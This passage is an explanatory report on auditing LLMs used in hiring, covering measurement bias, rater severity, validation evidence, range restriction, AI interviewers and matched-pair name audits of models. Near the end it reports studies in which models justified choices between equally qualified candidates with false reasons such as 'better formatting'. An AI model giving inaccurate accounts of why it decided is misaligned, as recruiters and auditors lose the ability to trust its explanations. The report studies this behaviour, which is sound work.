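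An unbiased test does not equalise error rates either. In the example, suppose ability has a standard deviation of 10 in each group, people with a true ability of at least 60 are suitable, and the test selects everyone who scores at least 60. It then selects 85% of suitable people in group 1 and 78% in group 2 (the true positive rates). Of the people it selects, 85% in group 1 and 67% in group 2 are suitable. Borsboom and colleagues proved that the group with the higher average does better on both measures whenever abilities are normally distributed with equal spread. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected some details of the original proofs and extended the result to many other distributions, although the true positive rates can then be equal in special cases. An auditor who finds unequal true positive rates therefore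 cannot conclude that the score has measurement bias.

### An LLM as a rater

DIF analysis does not transfer directly to an LLM that reads a whole application, since there are no separate questions to check. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine-learning equivalent in 2019. They suggested comparing the inputs of people from different groups who get the same score from a model, such as the incomes of loan applicants with the same predicted chance of repaying.

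An LLM that marks interview answers or essays is easier to check, because it does the job of a human rater. Experts who do not know the candidates' groups can score the same answers, and the auditor can compare the LLM's ratings of answers to which the experts gave the same score. In this invented example, the experts and the LLM both use a five-point scale:

| Expert score | Group 1: answers | Group 1: average LLM rating | Group 2: answers | Group 2: average LLM rating |
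|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.4 | 50 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.2 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 3.9 | 20 | 3.7 |

The LLM's average ratings are 3.39 for group 1 and 2.74 for group 2, a gap of 0.65. Most of that gap arises because the experts also scored group 1's answers higher. At each expert score, the LLM rates group 2's answers 0.2 lower than group 1's. The *standardized mean difference* is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of group 2 answers at each score. *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) evaluates this and other statistics for questions with more than two possible scores.

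The 0.2 gap may not be bias, because Millsap's arithmetic applies here too. Experts are inconsistent, and if their scores have a reliability of 0.7 within each group, answers with the same expert score will differ slightly in average quality between the groups. The experts' averages differ by 0.6 points, so a fair LLM would show a matched gap of about 0.18. If four experts scored each answer independently and the auditor matched on their average, this false gap would shrink to about 0.06. Extra experts do not help if they all underrate group 2, because an LLM with the same bias would seem fair.

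Subtracting LLM scores from human scores can mislead in a different way. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) tests fairness by comparing this difference across groups defined by age and race. In the table, the LLM's scores exceed the experts' by an average of 0.09 points for group 1 and 0.04 for group 2, so the two groups appear to be scored almost alike. But the LLM uses a narrower range of scores than the experts and gives weak answers higher scores than they do. Group 2 has more weak answers, so this hides most of the 0.2 gap.

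*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025) compared an LLM's essay scores with human ones. The LLM's errors were larger for non-native English writers than for native ones when it correctly guessed a writer's first language, and smaller when it guessed wrong. Gender generally made little difference. The language result is consistent with the LLM reacting to signs of a foreign writer, but essays that reveal a first language probably also contain more unusual English, which may be harder to score. The comparison also measured only the size of the errors, so larger errors could include scores that were too high.

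A simpler design keeps the answer fixed and changes only the description of the writer given to the model. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, scored identical writing differently depending on the student's described race, social class and school. This design needs no expert scores, but it cannot detect a bias against the way a group writes.

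Raters also differ in *severity*, or how harshly they mark everyone. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English. The models' average scores for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although each model's scores correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing a model with a newer version moved the average by up to 133 points.

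A model that scores everyone equally harshly does not have measurement bias, but its severity can create a group difference if an employer changes models between groups of applicants. Suppose a company scores mostly recent graduates in spring, upgrades to a harsher or more lenient model, and scores mostly older applicants in autumn. Equally good answers would then get different scores depending largely on age. Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule, and found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study.

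For qualities such as "culture fit", there may be no trusted expert score. An auditor might then match candidates on the LLM's own total and look for group differences in its sub-scores, such as clarity and teamwork. This is a severe form of the circularity in DIF analysis. If the model underrates group 2 by 0.3 points on every sub-score, it also lowers that group's totals, so the auditor will find no difference between matched candidates. This could realistically happen because a rater's overall impression tends to affect all the sub-scores, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Sunkavalli found that asking for each sub-score in a separate request halved the effect. The auditor could detect the 0.3-point gap by comparing unmatched averages, but could not distinguish it from a real difference between the groups.

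### Human questionnaires given to language models

Researchers also give LLMs personality and attitude questionnaires written for people, and describe the models as anxious, agreeable or prejudiced based on the results. The groups here are humans and LLMs. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues against interpreting a model's score like a person's without first testing for measurement invariance between the two groups.

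Most of the evidence suggests that personality questionnaires don't measure the same traits in LLMs as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies of the "Big Five" personality traits. People's answers to these questionnaires form five clusters, one for each trait, but factor analysis did not find the same five in LLMs' answers. In a 2023 study, three models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content, even when two statements had opposite meanings. The answers were often consistent enough to look reliable by the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, even though the five-trait structure fitted them badly.

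Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how this can happen. Some statements in their questionnaire express a trait directly, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and others express its opposite, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who tends to agree with everything gives high answers to both. Let *m* be the midpoint of the answer scale, *T* the trait and *B* this tendency, or *response bias*:

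average answer to direct statements = *T* + *B*

average answer to reversed statements = 2*m* − *T* + *B*

The two averages correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in response bias. For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 across 56 LLMs. Response bias accounted for an estimated 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. Five models gave the same answer to every statement.

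The ten proprietary models had less response bias than the open ones, so newer models may do better, but size alone did little to reduce it. Meyer and colleagues could also change a model's apparent personality by choosing which statements to include.

*MindShift* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the MMPI, a clinical personality test. Large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time when prompts told them to adopt a trait, and Cronbach's alpha was around 0.8, similar to the human figure. The first result shows that models can recognize what the questions are about and answer to fit an assigned trait. It doesn't show that a model's score without such a prompt measures a lasting trait, and response bias can also produce a high alpha.

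Questionnaires given to people do not always meet the standard either. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that the human values index it is based on lacks measurement invariance across countries, and that researchers dispute whether strict invariance is a reasonable requirement. Small departures may be tolerable when comparing two human populations. The reversed correlations in Meyer and colleagues' data are much harder to excuse, because they mean the questionnaire mostly measures something other than the trait.

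Factor analysis, reliability and percentiles are also hard to use when auditing a single model, because they depend on differences among many test-takers. Asking one model the same questions a thousand times does not create a thousand test-takers, since its answers vary only through randomness in how it generates text. Using many models helps somewhat, but 56 models is a small sample for a 300-item questionnaire, and models from the same developer are often similar.

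The auditor can still separate trait from response bias in one model with the two equations. Suppose that on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a model averages 4.2 on the direct statements about neuroticism and 3.8 on the reversed ones. Half the difference between the averages is 0.2, which is added to the midpoint to give a trait estimate of 3.2. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives a response bias of 1.0. A questionnaire with only direct statements would have given the model a neuroticism score of 4.2. Even the corrected score is informative only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks this for tests of sexism, racism and morality by comparing models' scores with their behaviour in realistic tasks.

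## Validation: showing that a score measures what the job requires

Hiring by lottery would treat groups equally, but only because a lottery ignores everything about the applicants, including whether they can do the job. Suppose the employer in the earlier example, with two groups of 1,000, filled the same 920 jobs by drawing 460 names from each group. The impact ratio would be 1. Every applicant would have a 46% chance of a job, so capable applicants would have the same chance in both groups, which meets Cole's definition of fairness. But only 460 of the 920 recruits would succeed, compared with 690 of the 920 people the test selected.

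Equal results therefore cannot show that a selection procedure is any good, so the employer also has to validate it.

### Three kinds of evidence for one job

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies are now withdrawing, accept three kinds of evidence. Each normally starts with a *job analysis*, a record of what workers do, how often they do it and how much it matters. Suppose a company hires agents to answer customers' billing questions. Its job analysis shows that agents spend most of their time tracing charges through customers' records and explaining them, and that a wrong explanation is the most expensive mistake.

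*Criterion-related* evidence is a statistical relationship between scores and a measure of the work. In a *predictive* study, the company could give a reasoning test to 200 applicants, hire people without looking at the scores, and later compare the scores with the share of bills each agent explained correctly. In a *concurrent* study, it would test its current agents and use existing records, which is faster. Under the guidelines, the relationship must normally be significant at the 5% level. With 200 people, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough, so a test can meet this standard and still be of little use.

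*Content* evidence shows that the test is a fair sample of the job. The company might give applicants five anonymised bills and its help pages, and ask them to write replies. Experts would check the exercise against the job analysis. Content evidence requires no performance data, but the guidelines do not allow it for broad traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership. It also does not suit skills that recruits will learn on the job, so the company could not use it to justify testing applicants on billing software it teaches every new agent.

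*Construct* evidence is for tests that measure traits. If the company uses a questionnaire to find patient agents, it has to show that the work calls for patience, that the questionnaire measures patience, and that patient agents do the important parts of the job better. Construct evidence is the most demanding of the three kinds because the last step usually requires performance data as well.

The company must justify its cutoff separately. Under the guidelines, a cutoff should be consistent with what employers normally expect of acceptable workers. If experts judge that a barely acceptable agent would get three of the five bills right, a cutoff of five rejects people who can do the job. To rank applicants by score, the company also needs evidence that people with higher scores perform better, and by enough to matter.

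### Validity as an argument about a use

Psychologists no longer treat these as three types of validity, any one of which is enough to make a test valid. In 1989 Samuel Messick described validity as a single judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions people base on scores. Michael Kane later proposed that testers write out this judgement as an argument and examine its weakest step.

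For the billing exercise, the argument has four steps. First, the graders mark the replies correctly. Second, an applicant who does well on these five bills would do well on others. Third, someone who explains bills well in writing can also explain them by phone. Fourth, hiring everyone who gets at least three right gives the company suitable agents. Even with perfect grading, the argument would fail if agents did nearly all their work by phone and their writing skill did little to predict how well they spoke.

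The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose 2014 edition still appears to be current, follow this view and define validity in terms of the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. They list five sources of evidence: the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, the relationships among the questions, the relationships between scores and other variables, and the consequences of testing. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) applied the same approach to hiring in the 2018 edition of its *Principles*, which centres on whether scores support conclusions about behaviour at work.

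A vendor's claim that its model is "valid" is incomplete unless it specifies a use. A rating that is good enough for deciding which applicants to phone first might not be nearly good enough for rejecting people automatically.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The correlation between scores and performance is called a *validity coefficient*. Its practical meaning is easiest to see when half of all applicants would succeed and the employer hires the half with the highest scores. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the share of recruits who succeed is

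1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A lottery (*r* = 0) gives 50%. A coefficient of 0.3 gives 60%, and 0.5 gives 67%.

Employers rarely observe this coefficient directly, because they see outcomes only for the people they hired. If they hired on the test, those people all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes the relationship with performance look weaker. This is called *range restriction*. Let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among recruits divided by that among applicants. The correlation among recruits is then

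*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

Hiring the top half of applicants on the test reduces the standard deviation of scores to 0.60 of its original size, so a true coefficient of 0.50 would appear as 0.33. An analyst who knows *u* can reverse the formula to recover the 0.50. But calculating *u* requires the applicants' scores, which many studies lack.

### How a settled estimate changed

In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of research that gave both cognitive tests and structured interviews a coefficient of 0.51. (In a structured interview, the employer asks every applicant the same planned questions.) Psychologists relied on these figures for more than twenty years. Then Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the usual correction for range restriction had been far too large:

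| | Cognitive tests | Structured interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation in the studies behind the 1998 figure | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| After correcting for unreliable performance ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| After also correcting for range restriction (1998 estimate) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Revised estimate (2022) | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Researchers who combined many studies usually took the correction from the few that had recorded applicants' scores and applied it to all of them. Those few were predictive studies, in which the employer may have hired on the test itself. In a concurrent study, the employer had chosen its workers by some other method, which narrows their test scores much less. For example, hiring the top half of applicants on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test reduces the standard deviation of test scores to about 0.92 of its original size, compared with 0.60 when hiring on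 the test.

The correction for cognitive tests had a different source. Hunter used workers from many different jobs as a stand-in for applicants, and assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as workers' scores. Sackett and colleagues calculated that hiring could narrow the spread this much only if the method used to select the workers correlated at least 0.80 with the test. The highest such correlations they could find were around 0.50.

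Removing the correction lowers the figure for cognitive tests from 0.51 to 0.36, which is most of the total drop. The remaining 0.05 comes from adding other sets of studies and including jobs of every level of complexity, since the 1998 figure covered only jobs of medium complexity. For structured interviews, removing the correction gives 0.37, and a newer set of studies raises the average to 0.42. Unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19. In the example where half of applicants would succeed, these revisions lower the success rate among recruits from 67% to 60% for cognitive tests and to 64% for structured interviews.

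Critics replied that the new figures also rest on an assumption. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) objected that Sackett and colleagues did not use real data to check how much range restriction concurrent studies have. Oh and colleagues described settings where the restriction would be substantial. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) answered in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that such settings are uncommon. Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower estimates but doubted the use of any corrected coefficient in selection.

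The critics are right that the missing applicant scores leave the size of the restriction uncertain. Sackett and colleagues accept that there is often some restriction, so the true figure for cognitive tests may be a little above 0.31. But the old method needed a less plausible assumption, that restriction in a small and unusual subset of studies was typical of the rest. The lower figure also had a precedent in 1989, when the National Research Council's committee estimated an average of 0.30 for the General Aptitude Test Battery, the test whose studies produced the 1998 estimate for cognitive tests.

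Despite hundreds of studies and decades of agreement, the estimate was wrong because it relied on a mistaken assumption about people whose scores nobody had recorded. Audits of LLM screeners will have the same gap in their data. If a model's scores correlate 0.30 with performance among all applicants and the employer hires the top 20% on those scores, the correlation among the people hired will be about 0.15, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model has got worse. Employers can avoid much of this problem by keeping every applicant's score. They could also advance a small random sample of applicants regardless of score, which would show how some low scorers turn out.

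### Agreement with recruiters

The easiest way to check an LLM screener is to compare its ratings with those of recruiters. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, describes a study that did this with GPT-4 and real résumés. GPT-4's ratings agreed with the recruiters' only to a limited extent. Changing the prompt improved some of the correlations but did not make the two sets of ratings interchangeable.

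Closer agreement would not have established much. Suppose recruiters' ratings correlate 0.2 with job performance, and a model's ratings correlate 0.5 with the recruiters'. If the model knows nothing about performance beyond what it shares with the recruiters, its own coefficient is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The two correlations do not settle the matter, however, because the possible values are

0.5 × 0.2 ± √[(1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.2²)]

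which runs from −0.75 to 0.95. A model could disagree with recruiters because it misreads résumés or because it reads them better, and only performance data can distinguish between these cases.

### Recognising the better résumé

Castleman and colleagues did without performance data by building pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better. They started from 186 job advertisements, and for each job they removed one to three required qualifications from a complete résumé or added one to three preferred ones. Nine models were asked to pick the better résumé in each pair and could decline to choose. Some additional pairs had equal qualifications, so declining was the correct answer.

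The difficulty of the task made a large difference. When candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which LLM had written the résumés, and GPT-4o mini in 50% to 59%. With three qualifications between them, the figures rose to 99% and 86% to 97%. The results for software engineering jobs show why a single accuracy figure can mislead:

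| Model | Picked the better candidate | Declined to choose | Picked the worse candidate | Declined when candidates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

The two Llama models were almost equally accurate, but the smaller one picked the worse candidate seven times as often. An employer that sends undecided cases to a recruiter would be much better off with the larger model. Gemma was nearly as accurate as Claude, but it usually chose between equal candidates without a good reason.

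Castleman and colleagues call the first column "criterion validity", which is easily confused with criterion-related evidence. The experiment has no measure of job performance, so its results are closer to content evidence. They show whether a model can check a résumé against stated requirements, an ability the researchers treat as necessary but not sufficient for a valid screener. Accuracy averaged nine percentage points lower on anonymised résumés that people had posted to Reddit, so the results on constructed résumés probably overstate the models' accuracy. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

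In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same approach to test how the format of a question affects the answer. They took 14 jobs in India, from software engineering to surgery, and wrote 15 versions of a résumé for each. One version had all the required qualifications, seven lacked one or more of them, and seven had extra ones. Four open-weight models assessed each of the 210 résumés in several formats, 20 times each. The formats were a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

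Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, and yes-or-no decisions reflected them worst. MiniMax-M3 gave the complete résumé for a backend software engineer an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. With the checklist, the rate at which models detected missing required qualifications ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

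The order of the résumés also mattered. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's résumé came second. When it came first, two of the models chose the stronger candidate less than half the time.

The same score meant different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff on each model's scores that best reproduced its own yes-or-no decisions, and found values from 53 to 73. An employer that kept a cutoff of 60 while switching models could change its hiring standard without noticing. Nobody has shown that the models' decisions are right, and Roy and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish whether the scores predict employment outcomes.

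### AI interviewers and what happened next

The largest experiment that follows applicants into jobs compares human and AI interviewers. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Everyone who completed the interview then took a standardised test of language and reasoning. In all three conditions, human recruiters reviewed the interview and test before deciding whom to hire.

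| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Started and were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Share of starters still employed after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The AI interviews led to 12% more offers and 18% more job starts per application. People who started were equally likely to stay whichever interviewer they had (last row, calculated from the study's counts). The AI interviews therefore helped the company fill more jobs without losing recruits faster, but there is no sign that the extra recruits were better matched to the work than the others.

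Jabarian and Henkel think the AI agent collected more useful information. It covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 topics on the company's list, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, even though 7% of its interviews had technical failures and 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. The result is harder to interpret because recruiters assessed their own interviews in the human condition and someone else's in the AI condition, and they knew which was which. They might have been more generous to applicants they had not met.

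A month of employment is also a limited measure of performance. Jabarian and Henkel's revised paper (2026) reports no decline in hired workers' productivity. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, only some of the recruits had performance records, and the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

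The experiment provides good evidence about using an AI to conduct interviews, but almost none about using one to score them, because no AI score affected the decision. To test scoring, the company could have a model rate every transcript, hide the ratings from recruiters, and compare them with later performance. *Better Together* (2025) comes closer to testing scoring, since its AI interviewer writes a report on each candidate for recruiters. But its outcome measure is whether candidates pass the final round of hiring, which is another human judgement. Only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited in its first experiment completed the AI interview, so any result applies to a partly self-selected group.

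### Validating a model and its prompt

Job analysis applies to LLM screening with little change, and may matter more there. A recruiter may know that a job does not need the degree its advertisement asks for, but a model told to apply the advertisement will probably reject people without one. That would repeat the problem with Duke Power's diploma requirement. The criteria in the prompt should therefore come from an analysis of the work. "Leadership potential" is also harder to validate as a criterion than experience handling billing disputes, because the guidelines do not accept content evidence for such a broad trait.

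The guidelines' documentation rules also suit LLMs. An employer should record the job, the sample, the outcome measure, the results and the reason for the cutoff. For an LLM, it should also record the exact prompt, the model version and the answer format. Under the guidelines, a test's reputation or its publisher's promotional material cannot substitute for evidence of validity, and a high score on a general AI benchmark should not either.

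Employers can now search much faster for an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact. Developing a second written test could take months, but an employer can try twenty prompts for a language model on the same past applications in an afternoon. The revised estimates also make the search more promising for traditional procedures. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues describe the conventional view that giving cognitive tests less weight reduces adverse impact but also greatly reduces validity. That loss of validity looks smaller if the tests predict performance less well than psychologists believed.

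Because it is easy to try many prompts, an employer may choose one that did well partly by chance. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true coefficient of 0.30, and the employer tests them on 200 workers. If their chance errors were independent, the best prompt would have a measured coefficient of about 0.42. Testing every prompt on the same workers makes the errors correlated, so the exaggeration would be smaller in practice, but the employer should still test the chosen prompt on a new group of people.

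Prompts create a more basic problem, because changing one can change what the test measures. A recruiter can add "prefer candidates from fast-growing companies" to a prompt in seconds, whereas a printed test stays the same until someone rewrites it. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared ordinary screening, in which a model makes one judgement, with an exchange between an agent for the candidate and an agent for the employer. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications but not the same ones, and some of the choices changed in a repeat run. An employer that monitored only its pass rate would not have noticed that different applications were passing.

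Old evidence may no longer hold after a model update, even if the prompt stays the same. Roy and colleagues recommend reassessing a system when its model, prompt, format or screening rules change. High agreement between versions is reassuring, but reassessment is still needed. If the old version's scores correlated 0.30 with performance and the new version's scores correlate 0.9 with the old ones, the formula for agreement with recruiters shows that the new scores' correlation with performance could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. Values near 0.27 are far more likely than the extremes, but the employer cannot assume them. It can check by rescoring old applications with the new version, if it kept them and its contract lets it stay on the old version until the check is complete.

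The reasons a model gives for a score are weak evidence of how it reached that score. The 2014 *Standards* count how people arrive at their answers as evidence of validity, and an LLM's written explanation looks like the same kind of evidence. But Castleman and colleagues found that models justified choices between equal candidates with false claims, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Claude 4 Sonnet not mentioning race and gender in Karvonen and Marks's experiment is a similar case.

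Roy and colleagues checked whether models' reasons stayed consistent with the résumé and the decision when someone asked for a different result. In all 93 cases where the request reversed the decision, the justification had a new problem. When the decision held, this happened in only 8 of 2,098 cases. So the model's account usually fits its decision, which is useful to a recruiter checking for obvious errors, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the decision. An auditor can learn more by removing a qualification from the résumé and seeing whether the score falls.

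## Changing only the applicant's name: matched-pair audits of language models

An auditor can test the effect of group membership in the same way as that of a qualification, by changing it and leaving the rest of the résumé alone. For example, the auditor submits the same application twice, once as Emily Walsh and once as Lakisha Washington. If the model treats the two versions differently, the cause is either the name or randomness in the model's answers. This *matched-pair audit*, which comes from labour economics rather than psychometrics, is now the usual test of LLMs for hiring bias.

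### Invented applicants for real jobs

Economists could not measure discrimination well from surveys, because two workers who look identical in survey data may look different to an employer. Some researchers therefore trained pairs of actors, one White and one from a minority, and sent them to the same job interviews. But two actors always differ in more than race, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could affect their behavior. Written applications avoid both problems, and British researchers began using them around 1970.

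*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) made the method famous. The two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Each employer typically received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each had a distinctively Black name. Résumés with White names received one callback for about every 10 sent, compared with one for about every 15 with Black names. A White name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

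*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes a much larger version of the experiment, with 83,000 applications. Bommasani and colleagues later reanalysed its data for repeated rejections. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

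### What the method estimates

For application *i*, let *D*ᵢ(White) be the decision when the applicant has a White name and *D*ᵢ(Black) the decision when the same applicant has a Black name, with 1 for selection and 0 for rejection. The method estimates

the average of *D*ᵢ(White) − *D*ᵢ(Black)

across the applications, names and jobs in the experiment. This is the effect of the name with the written qualifications held fixed.

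An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent each employer different résumés and assigned the names at random, which makes the groups equally qualified on average. A model that receives each version in a separate request has no record of the other one, so an auditor can see both decisions for the same application. Only pairs with different decisions then affect the result. If the model selects only the White-named version in *b* pairs and only the Black-named version in *c* pairs, out of *N* pairs in total:

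gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between *b*, the number of pairs in which only the first version was selected, and *c*, the number in which only the second was. Its statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value of 3.84 or more is significant at the 5% level. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 selected only the White-named version in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443. The gap is 2.1 percentage points and the statistic is 186.

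Names can affect individual decisions even when the gap between races is near zero. In the same experiment, GPT-oss-120b gave different decisions in 2,803 pairs (12%), but these favored each race about equally often (1,382 to 1,421). Some applicants apparently gained or lost because of their name, although neither race did overall. An auditor can check how many of these differences are random by submitting the same application twice.

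Researchers like the method because it requires neither real applicants nor data on later job performance, and an outsider can use it without the vendor's help. The results are also legally relevant because an employer that treats an applicant differently based on perceived race has engaged in *disparate treatment*, regardless of its overall selection rates. Kline and colleagues consider it unclear whether audit statistics could win a case on their own.

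### Why other fairness tests can disagree

Suppose the model from the earlier case, which penalises career gaps but ignores names, rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year and passes 60% of the other applicants. If 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 have such a gap, it selects 54% of group 1 and 42% of group 2. The impact ratio is 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. A matched-pair audit would find no bias, because changing the name never changes the decision.

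The impact ratio can also be 1 when names affect who is selected. Suppose group 2's applicants have slightly better résumés, so that 53% of them would pass under group 1 names, compared with 50% of group 1. If a group 2 name lowers the chance of passing by three percentage points, the screener selects 50% of each group, even though it rejects some people in group 2 because of their names.

The audit does not measure predictive bias either. Suppose people in group 2 perform better than people in group 1 with identical résumés. A model that ignores names gives both the same score, so using one rule to predict performance from scores for both groups will underpredict group 2's performance. A model that added just enough points for a group 2 name to correct this would meet Cleary's condition but fail the matched-pair audit. Which result matters more depends on whether the employer may use group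 membership at all, which US law generally prohibits.

### Early audits of language models

Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the first LLM audits of this kind in 2023. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues cite it as finding disparities similar to those they found, while other early audits found the opposite.

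Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to get the résumés and transcripts of recorded interviews for 801 applicants to teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and had eight models rate the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow federal discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

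*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tested a different kind of system and found a very different result. The system ranked résumés by how closely their text matched a job description, as a search engine might. Résumés with White or male names came out ahead of those with Black or female names in up to 85.1% of cases. This figure measures how often a group came out ahead, not by how much, so it can't be compared with a gap in selection rates.

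In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned names and qualifications instead of creating exact pairs. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored 0.07 points below White applicants, so an audit of race alone would have missed most of the differences between these groups.

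These gaps are small, but they can still change who passes, because GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five and a few applicants can move by a whole step. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar White men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely. For the journal version in 2025, An and colleagues tested five models and found differences of about 1 to 3 points. All five favoured women and most penalised Black men, according to the researchers' own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025).

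Some audits report much larger effects in standard deviations, which need careful interpretation. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies, which can show whether a model penalises one group or rewards another. It found some differences of more than two standard deviations, but explains that this can happen when a model gives almost everyone the same score. For example, if the standard deviation of the scores is half a point, a one-point gap is two standard deviations.

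### Fourteen models and a reversal

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used similar names and procedures to Kline and colleagues' experiment on fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. For each job posting, the researchers created four pairs of profiles that differed only in a Black or White name, and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They also compared male and female names, in 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. These are seven of the models that took both tests:

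| Model | Released | Said yes (race test) | Race gap (+ favours White names) | Gender gap (+ favours male names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
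| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. Most of the newer models significantly favoured Black and female names. The researchers think that later alignment training first reversed the bias and then, in some models, removed it. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that alignment increased models' preference for Black and female candidates.

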